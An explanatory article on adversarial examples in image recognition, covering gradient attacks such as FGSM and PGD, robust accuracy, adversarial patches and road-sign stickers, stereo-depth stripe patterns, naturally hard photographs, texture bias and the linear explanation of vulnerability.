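# Adversarial examples in image recognition and what they show about learned models

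## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although people still judge it correctly. In the most familiar cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint to notice. For example, an altered photograph of a panda looks the same to a person, but a model that labelled the original correctly labels the altered version "gibbon", and with more confidence. Malware detectors, spam filters and speech recognisers have the same weakness. Image models have received most of the attention, and they suit a newcomer because anyone can compare the two pictures and see that the right answer has not changed.

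Whether a model has misclassified an altered image depends on the answer a person would give. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) counts the image as misclassified when the model's label differs from the label people gave the original, which works as long as the alteration doesn't change what the picture shows. The alteration is often invisible, but the paper points out that the definition doesn't require this.

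### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. In an ordinary file each is a whole number from 0 to 255, but researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels square (784 numbers each). CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes (3,072 numbers each), and ImageNet has more than a million photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 categories.

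A classifier is a function that takes such a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, along with a confidence for every label in the set. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, gives ResNet-50 as a popular example. It is a fifty-layer network trained on a million ImageNet pictures to choose among 1,000 labels. The confidences add up to 1, but answers with a confidence of 0.99 are not guaranteed to be right 99 times in 100.

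Nobody writes this function by hand. It contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters (θ for short), and training sets them. For each labelled image the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as

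J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the confidence that the model gives to the true label y for the image x. A confidence of 0.9 in the true label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then works out how the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards researchers try the model on images they held back from training. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

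An attack runs the same machinery the other way round. The lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems next to each other. Training looks for the parameters that make the loss small:

minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y).

The attacker leaves the parameters as they are and looks for a perturbation δ, a change to the image, that makes the loss large:

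maximise over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y),

where Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The gradient that matters for an attack therefore has one entry for every number in the image, and each entry tells how the loss changes as that number goes up. The routine that computes gradients for training, backpropagation, computes this one too, in a single pass. Anyone who holds the model can have it at almost no cost.

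### The perturbation budget

If Δ had no limits, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could paint an ostrich over the dog. Researchers therefore choose a way to measure the change and set a maximum size, ε, called the perturbation budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows and so should not alter the label.

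Two measures dominate. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image,

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|,

so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number in the picture, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²),

which permits a large change in a few places or a slight one everywhere. The standard budgets, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted for their public ranking of models, are 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. These are not equally generous. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows about 2.3 brightness levels per number. A perturbation that uses the full 8 levels everywhere has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget.

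Neither norm matches human perception very well. Moving a picture one pixel to the left changes many pixel values but hardly changes what anyone sees. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets based on these norms are "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend them as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails under a tiny, well-defined change will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands the tiny changes may still fail under the more realistic ones.

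Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as "undoing training", since it increases the loss that training reduced. On ImageNet the result can be dull because many categories are so similar. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of one breed of sled dog being mistaken for another. A targeted attack has to produce a label chosen in advance, which the attacker does by lowering the loss for that label. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label the network had considered least likely for the picture, which produced mistakes such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. The choice of target can be arbitrary. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) used demonstration code from a commercial software package, and the only significant edit replaced "great white shark"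 with "cabbage butterfly" as the target. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network, then labelled a golden retriever as a cabbage butterfly, although a person could not see any change to the picture.

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to submit images and see the labels or confidences the model returns. The attacker can still use those answers to train a substitute model, then attack the substitute and try the resulting images on the real model, where they may also work. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to test defences in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands white-box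 attacks also withstands black-box ones, but a model tested only against black-box attacks may have survived because those attacks happened to be weak.

### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported the surprising finding that the best image networks of the day failed under changes people could hardly see. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already used gradients against classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They altered handwritten digits and malicious PDF files, within a distance limit, until support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and small neural networks misclassified them.

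They posed the search as a problem of finding the nearest wrong answer. Given an image x whose m numbers lie between 0 and 1, and any label l other than the one the network f gives it, find the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The first condition demands the chosen label, which makes the attack a targeted one, and the second keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they replaced the strict demand for label l with a penalty and minimised

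c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts against the wish for label l. They tried different values of c until the minimiser carried the label they wanted. The answer is an approximation, so an even smaller change may exist.

The search succeeded for every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, on every network they studied. One of those networks was AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. The paper shows varied photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly beside near-identical copies, all of which it labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, measured as the root-mean-square change per number on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than two of the 255 brightness levels. Szegedy and colleagues say they chose the examples strictly at random, with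 no selection afterwards. This matters because hand-picked failures would have shown only that failures exist somewhere. They got the same result with a car detector, which stopped recognising cars. The detector was built on a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images.

On MNIST, reducing accuracy on the training digits to zero took average distortions of 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the model, which is roughly ten to twenty times the figure for AlexNet. The model that required the most distortion was very heavily constrained, but it also got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong.

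Adversarial examples might have exploited flaws peculiar to one network, caused by its random starting parameters or its particular sample of training images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layers as A, on the second. Each network misclassified only about 2% of ordinary test digits. For each network, the researchers made adversarial versions of the test digits that it always misclassified, then tested them on the other two networks. They repeated the test after enlarging the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1.

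| Made against | Tried on | Training images | Error at smallest change (about 0.06) | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |

This carrying-over from one model to another is called transfer. The table shows that it occurs even between models trained on separate data, since the smallest changes more than doubled the normal error rate, while random noise of the same size barely affected it. But the effect at that size is modest, and more than nine in ten of the images that fooled A did not fool C. Error rates reached 22 to 50% only with perturbations about two thirds larger. At that larger size, having training images in common also made a great difference,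 which suggests that transfer depends partly on the particular images and partly on something more general about the task. In a companion test on six models of different kinds, all trained on the same digits, the share of examples that transferred ranged from 2% to 87%.

Even so, networks trained with no images in common share some weak points, which rules out the simplest explanation, that all weak points are accidents of one training run. Any explanation of why adversarial examples exist must also account for this overlap.

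### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search is slow, because it solves a fresh optimisation problem for each image and for each value of c. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single line:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the perturbation, J is the loss, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies the signs by ε to get η. Adding η raises each number in the image by ε if its gradient entry is positive and lowers it by ε if the entry is negative.

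It may seem odd to discard the sizes of the entries, but under an L∞ budget this is the best use of the information. For a small change the loss is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ,

where the g's are the entries of the gradient. Each η may be anything between −ε and +ε, and no choice restricts any other. So each product is largest when its η sits at the edge of the budget with the same sign as its g, whether that g is large or tiny.

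Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Their model takes ten numbers, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability for "class 1". For the input (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1), the sum is −3 and the probability is about 5%. If each number moves by 0.5, up where its weight is +1 and down where it is −1, each change adds 0.5 to the sum. The sum rises from −3 to 2, and the probability rises to 88%. In this simple model, the approximation above is exact for the sum. In a deep network, it holds only near the starting image, and how far it can be trusted there has to be tested.

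The panda example comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who tested GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step of the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.007, it labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this ε to match the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, after conversion to GoogLeNet's numerical scale. They argued that a sensible classifier should not respond to differences finer than the camera or file format preserves.

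According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, the perturbation in the famous panda image is smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so an ordinary 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. The attack worked on numbers fed directly into the network, not on an image file that could be sent to someone. The same paper describes the panda image as having only a limited ability to mislead other models. The example is therefore good evidence about how GoogLeNet behaves but rather poor evidence about what an attacker could do in practice.

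Goodfellow and colleagues also used a single step on MNIST, with ε = 0.25, and got a simple linear classifier to misread 99.9% of the test digits. A maxout network, a kind of deep network then popular, misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible. The defence of using so large a change is that MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without trouble. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple method as support for their explanation that these networks respond to their inputs in a way that is too close to linear.

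### Projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the loss only near one image. If the loss curves, a single long step in the direction that looked best at the start can overshoot or lead the wrong way. Kurakin and colleagues saw this when they attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet network, on all 50,000 validation images. The fast method roughly halved accuracy even when it could change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels, the smallest limit they tried. Raising the limit had almost no further effect until about 32 levels. Accuracy fell towards zero near 128 levels, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

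Their remedy was to take many small steps and to measure the gradient afresh after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack of the field. With xᵗ for the image after t steps and α for the step size, it is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The part in brackets is a small fast-gradient-sign step. Π is the projection, which moves an image outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget, this is clipping. If a pixel value starts at 120 and the budget is 8 levels, it may range from 112 to 128, and if a step would take it to 129, the projection puts it back at 128. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length equals ε. "Ascent" would be a better word than "descent" because the attacker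 is raising the loss, but the name comes from treating the task as descent on the negative of the loss. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one level per step, which meant ten steps for a budget of 8 levels.

With their finer search, iterative attacks fooled Inception v3 more often at small budgets without ruining the picture. The version that aimed for the least likely label made most of the network's correct answers wrong with a fairly small ε. Biggio and colleagues had already used much the same loop of stepping and projecting, but Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to think that the loop comes close to finding the worst case.

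Any such search may get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest, because the loss of a deep network, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks and the search climbs the nearest one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and compared where the runs ended. For each image, the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. So an image can have many quite different adversarial versions close by, and it seems to matter little which one the search finds. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that there might be an isolated, much higher peak that none of the runs had reached.

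### Robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues define a model's robust accuracy as the fraction of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation the attacker's budget allows. This is a severe standard because an image does not count as correct if even one perturbation causes an error, and there are more possible perturbations than any computer could list.

It also makes the quantity practically impossible to compute. Croce and colleagues note that for L∞ and L2 budgets, the exact calculation is NP-hard (in effect, out of reach as the problem grows) even for a network with one layer. Researchers instead run attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. That figure is an upper bound, because an attack that fails on an image may only have been too weak or badly set up. Published robustness figures have often been too high for this reason. RobustBench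 therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. The set includes two variants of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients, and each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

Papers in the field now normally report both clean and robust accuracy. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench catalogue, a model trained specifically to resist attack, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Out of a hundred test pictures, this model misclassifies about six without an attack, and AutoAttack can make it misclassify at least another eighteen.

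Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper by asking how a network that generalises well to new photographs can fail on copies that people cannot tell from the originals. Wiyatno and colleagues still listed the cause as an open research question in 2019. Researchers have variously looked for it in the arithmetic of very long lists of numbers, in the images that models learn from, and in the networks that training produces. Part of the disagreement concerns how people compare with models. Carlini and colleagues called the gap between human and machine robustness "astonishingly large", but noted that people who see a picture only briefly also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples. Whichever explanation is right, Szegedy and colleagues could make AlexNet, which had passed the hardest public test of its day, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with changes that averaged less than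 two brightness levels. It is therefore unclear how well a score on held-out images predicts performance on inputs that nobody thought to try.

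## Failures on odd images, stickers and unaltered photographs

Researchers have found that image classifiers also fail in several ways that don't involve imperceptible perturbations. A model may assign a label with near certainty to an image that contains no object. One small region may outweigh the rest of the scene in determining the label. A model may also rely on texture or background where a person would rely on the object, and this last failure occurs in ordinary photographs, without an attacker.

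### Near-certain labels for static and patterns

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps, for each class, the image the network labels with the highest confidence. One version changed pixels independently and produced images that look like television static. The other changed small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical or repeating patterns. People had already used such formulas to breed recognisable pictures by hand, so this version was capable of producing them.

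For every digit from 0 to 9, the search took no more than 50 rounds to find static that LeNet, a network trained on MNIST digits, labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well on AlexNet, which has 1,000 ImageNet classes. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, although in 45 classes the search found static that AlexNet labelled with 99% confidence or more. The patterned images worked far better, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about what AlexNet gives to real photographs.

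Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures but mostly did not get them. Still, a person who knows the label can often see what in the image prompted it. The "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" shows red stitches against white, and the "remote control" is covered in rows of buttons. Many of the images repeat one element, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, confidence often fell a little. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons, so a network that had learned the object's overall structure should have become less confident as the copies multiplied.

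The researchers attribute these errors to the classifier learning only to tell classes apart. It divides all possible images among its classes, including vast numbers that resemble nothing in the training set, and an image far from the boundaries between classes gets a high confidence however odd it looks. AlexNet also has no label for "none of these", but that alone does not force the error, since the network could have spread its confidence over many classes.

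Nguyen and colleagues tried adding such a label as a remedy. They put their fooling images into an extra class, retrained the network and ran the search again. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference with digits, but one round with ImageNet cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred with the same kind of formula, into the new class, so at least part of what it had learned was to recognise the drawing method.

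Unaltered photographs can produce the same fault. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, choosing ones that a ResNet-50 nevertheless labelled with high confidence. They then tested whether low confidence could distinguish these pictures from ordinary ones, on a scale where guessing scores about 16.7% and perfect separation scores 100%. DenseNet-121, a different network, scored 16.1%. A vision transformer, a larger network of a newer type, scored only 24.8%, so the confidence of both networks gave almost no information about whether a picture belonged to a class they had been trained on.

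### Patches and road signs

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made no attempt to hide their change to the image. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the ImageNet network VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, leaving the banana in plain view, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had computed the sticker to work against many backgrounds, so one printed copy can be used in scenes its maker has never seen.

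The network could choose only one label for a photograph of several things, but none of them was a toaster. A picture of a real toaster, which Brown and colleagues used as a control, was much less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because of how networks learn to choose a single label. ImageNet gives each photograph one correct answer even when it shows several objects, so a network learns to find the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If this is right, a system that labels each object separately should call the patch a toaster and still label the banana correctly. The researchers expected this but did not test it. They also tried the printed patch on an outside phone app, and it fooled the app only when it filled a good part of the picture.

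Stickers on road signs made the subject famous outside the field. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Their classifier, which distinguished 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy on unaltered images, labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. They also filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It labelled a stop sign without stickers correctly in every test. A second classifier, with 95.7% accuracy on unaltered images, labelled a sign with stickers "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

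The margins were often narrow. In the stationary tests of the first classifier, confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%, and in the closest cases "Stop" was only a few points behind. The narrow margin makes no difference to a car that acts on the top label, but this is a different sort of failure from labelling an image "toaster" with 99% confidence. The tests also compared the altered sign with a clean one, not with one carrying ordinary stickers, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on the exact design.

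There are other reasons not to read these as failure rates for cars. Eykholt and colleagues built both road-sign classifiers themselves and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random cropping, the rates for the intended wrong label fell to 70% and 60%. The method also worked on a model they hadn't built, as a sticker on a microwave oven made the publicly available Inception v3 label the oven a phone in nine of ten views. But a real car must first use a detector to find the sign in a wide street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method did.

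### Stripes and distance

A more recent case involves errors in estimating distance rather than in labeling objects. The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes work led by Sara Rampazzi on stereo cameras, which estimate depth using two lenses set side by side. Black and white stripes, or any regularly repeated pattern, can make an object seem nearer or farther than it is. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The release gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often this happens.

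A stereo system estimates distance by finding the same point in the left and right images and measuring how far it has shifted between them. A smaller shift means a greater distance. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that a pattern repeating every s pixels matches almost equally well at the true shift d and at d + s, d + 2s and so on, or at d − s. Suppose the true shift is 20 pixels, the object is 10 metres away and the stripes repeat every 5 pixels. A match at 25 pixels would put the object at 8 metres, and a match at 15 would put it at about 13.3.

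The release calls this vulnerability "previously overlooked", which is too strong, because *DepthVanish* had studied such attacks a year earlier and cites older work on them. It also found that repetition alone is not always enough. A patch 7 metres away with a plainly repeated pattern was estimated to be 7.1 metres away, and only a more carefully spaced pattern had much effect.

The Florida team found the same weakness in several sensors, in AI models and in conventional algorithms that learn nothing from data. The weakness therefore comes from the task of matching two images, and can't be due only to what a network learned in training, as it might be with the toaster patch. So the team's defences change how the system handles repeated patterns instead of training it on more examples of stripes, which would be the usual response. Such errors "can also happen naturally," Rampazzi said. For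 example, a fence can have the same effect as an attacker's pattern.

### Photographs that nobody altered

The clearest evidence that models fail without an attacker is ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 ordinary photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, removed every one that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and selected clear, single-object pictures from the rest by hand. They used only 200 ImageNet classes, which are distinct enough that confusing them is a serious error, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle.

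On normal ImageNet pictures of these 200 classes, an ordinary network gets 90% or more right. On ImageNet-A the scores were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (on images perturbed during training) | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
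| Res2Net-152, a redesigned version | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

The graduate students who compiled the set got about 90%, by the researchers' estimate.

The researchers had kept only failures, so a score of 2% does not mean that a network fails on 98% of photographs. The dragonfly pictures give a rough idea of the proportion. Of 81,413 downloaded, 8,925 (11%) survived the filter, and some of those will have had the wrong tag or no clear dragonfly. The filter was strict, as it discarded a picture if the network got any of ten croppings right. The pictures were chosen with one type of network, but almost all of the others failed on them too, so the networks must share some tendencies. This is transfer again, as with the MNIST digits of Szegedy and colleagues, except that no one had computed a perturbation.

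Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described several patterns in the networks' errors. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with a species of monkey. They mistook tricycles for bicycles or circles. In successive pictures of one swimming alligator, the labels included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Colour also mattered. A network that had confidently labelled one picture "banana" labelled it correctly once the researchers changed its colours.

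The networks in the table are several years old, so their scores don't show what models can do now. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, BLIP2 and SigLIP2, models that learn from pictures paired with text, on ImageNet-A. Across ImageNet-A and other test sets without invisible noise, it found that versions of CLIP hardened against small perturbations can be more vulnerable than ordinary CLIP. The slightly lower score of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table is an early hint of the same pattern.

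### Texture against shape

Photographs collected from the web can show that a network errs, but it is hard to tell from them why, because texture, shape and background all vary together. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated texture from shape. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, include AlexNet and ResNet-50.) They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with the shape of one category and the texture of a second, drawn from 16 categories of objects. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

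There were 1,280 such images. People saw each for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither answer. The score counts only responses that match one of the two categories:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

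These networks' reliance on texture is not built into their design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for the standard version.

Researchers now dispute whether the test measures what it seems to measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the ratio ignores every answer that matches neither category. A model that finds the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% therefore gets the same score as one that finds them in 8% and 2%. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs answer with any of their usual labels, the networks found the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%,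 so the ratio left out most of their answers. Many of the images are also hard for people, who often disagreed about the textures.

Kim and colleagues built a cleaner test with 6,000 images, on which the texture preference of ResNet-50 fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which amounts to no preference. They note that a 2025 study by Burgert and colleagues had also found no strong reliance on texture. But the new images present shape and texture in pure form and do not set them against each other, so the 0.49 suggests that ResNet-50 can use either cue when few others are available. The elephant-skinned cat tests which cue the model follows when the two disagree. On that question, the original result seems to deserve more weight than its critics give it, at least for images in which both cues are easy to see.

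On the older kind of test, most standard networks still follow texture more than shape in recent results. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report that neural networks typically have shape scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.96 for adults. They raised a ResNet-50's score from 0.34 to 0.90 by starting its training on blurred, faint and colourless pictures and gradually sharpening them, to imitate a child's developing sight. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that standard networks mostly followed texture on a small conflict set, while networks trained with language guidance moved towards shape. On the cleaner test of Kim and colleagues, two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, followed shape throughout.

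A network with a high shape score may still not recognize shapes as people do. Lu and colleagues tested models on scenes whose parts form a large hidden shape, which people pick out easily. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which does well on the conflict test, found the shape in 14.32% of the scenes. Lu and colleagues' own network found it in 36.21%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o found it in 21.24% and 15.17%, even when prompted to look for it. Newer general-purpose models have since replaced both.

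### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that many of these failures are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the usual images but is not the rule people meant the model to learn. Cows mostly stand in green pastures, so a network can do well on cows by recognising grass. Held-out test pictures from the same source as the training pictures will not expose this, because those cows stand on grass too.

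A network can do fairly well on the standard ImageNet test by using only small patches of texture, and the test does not require it to learn more. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that processes images in squares of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate one square to another. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of the repainted pictures when it was trained and tested on those.

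Invisible perturbations and these other failures may not all have the same cause, although some papers link them to shortcut learning. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, list adversarial vulnerability among the traces of shortcut learning, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites natural adversarial examples as a sign that networks may rely on background or texture. If the cause were the same, a cure for one failure should help with the others, but often it hasn't. Training on repainted pictures changed how ResNet-50 classified the elephant-skinned cat, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A.

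The training scheme of Lu and colleagues is the best evidence on the other side. It used no perturbed images, yet it raised both the shape score and accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tried, the latter from 11% to 39%. They did not report results for AutoAttack, the harder standard test, so the true figure may be lower.

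## Explanation one: many tiny changes add up in a space of many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks respond to images too simply, and that adversarial examples result from adding up a very large number of inputs. Researchers had at first suspected almost the opposite, that the networks were so flexible that pockets of error remained between the training images.

### The linear argument

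The argument starts from a linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum, like the ten-number model of Zhang and Li. If w is the list of weights and η the perturbation, the altered image scores

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The perturbation therefore shifts the score by w·η, whatever the picture shows. If the attacker moves each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every input pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total shift is

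ε·m·n.

The budget's limit on the change to each number stays the same however many numbers there are, but the shift grows in proportion to that count, n.

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 0.007, as in the panda example. Changing one input number by ε then moves the score by only 0.00007, but changing all of them can move it by about 10.5. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic curve, a shift from −5 to 5.5 takes its confidence from under 1% to over 99%.

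Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by 0.007, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.03. The aligned change is stronger by a factor of √n, here 388. This would explain why random noise barely affected the networks of Szegedy and colleagues. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) contains an early proof that robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes diverge in high dimensions. The explanation also fits a control experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 added. The fast gradient sign method still made these networks misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% when they trained without noise.

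Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned change on a linear model they had trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and its error rate rose to 99% after a perturbation with ε = 0.25. The perturbation is the pattern of signs in the weights, and people can't see any trace of a 3 or a 7 in it.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually scaled up a perturbation, a maxout network's scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly. By contrast, RBF networks respond strongly only to images close to a stored template. A shallow one misread 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%. RBF networks also cope badly with ordinary variation between images.

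Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts behind the labels. They wrote that training has built "a Potemkin village that works well" on natural data but fails on inputs that rarely occur in it. The arithmetic alone does not support so strong a conclusion, because a sum over 150,528 inputs can be fragile even if every weight in it reflects something true about the objects.

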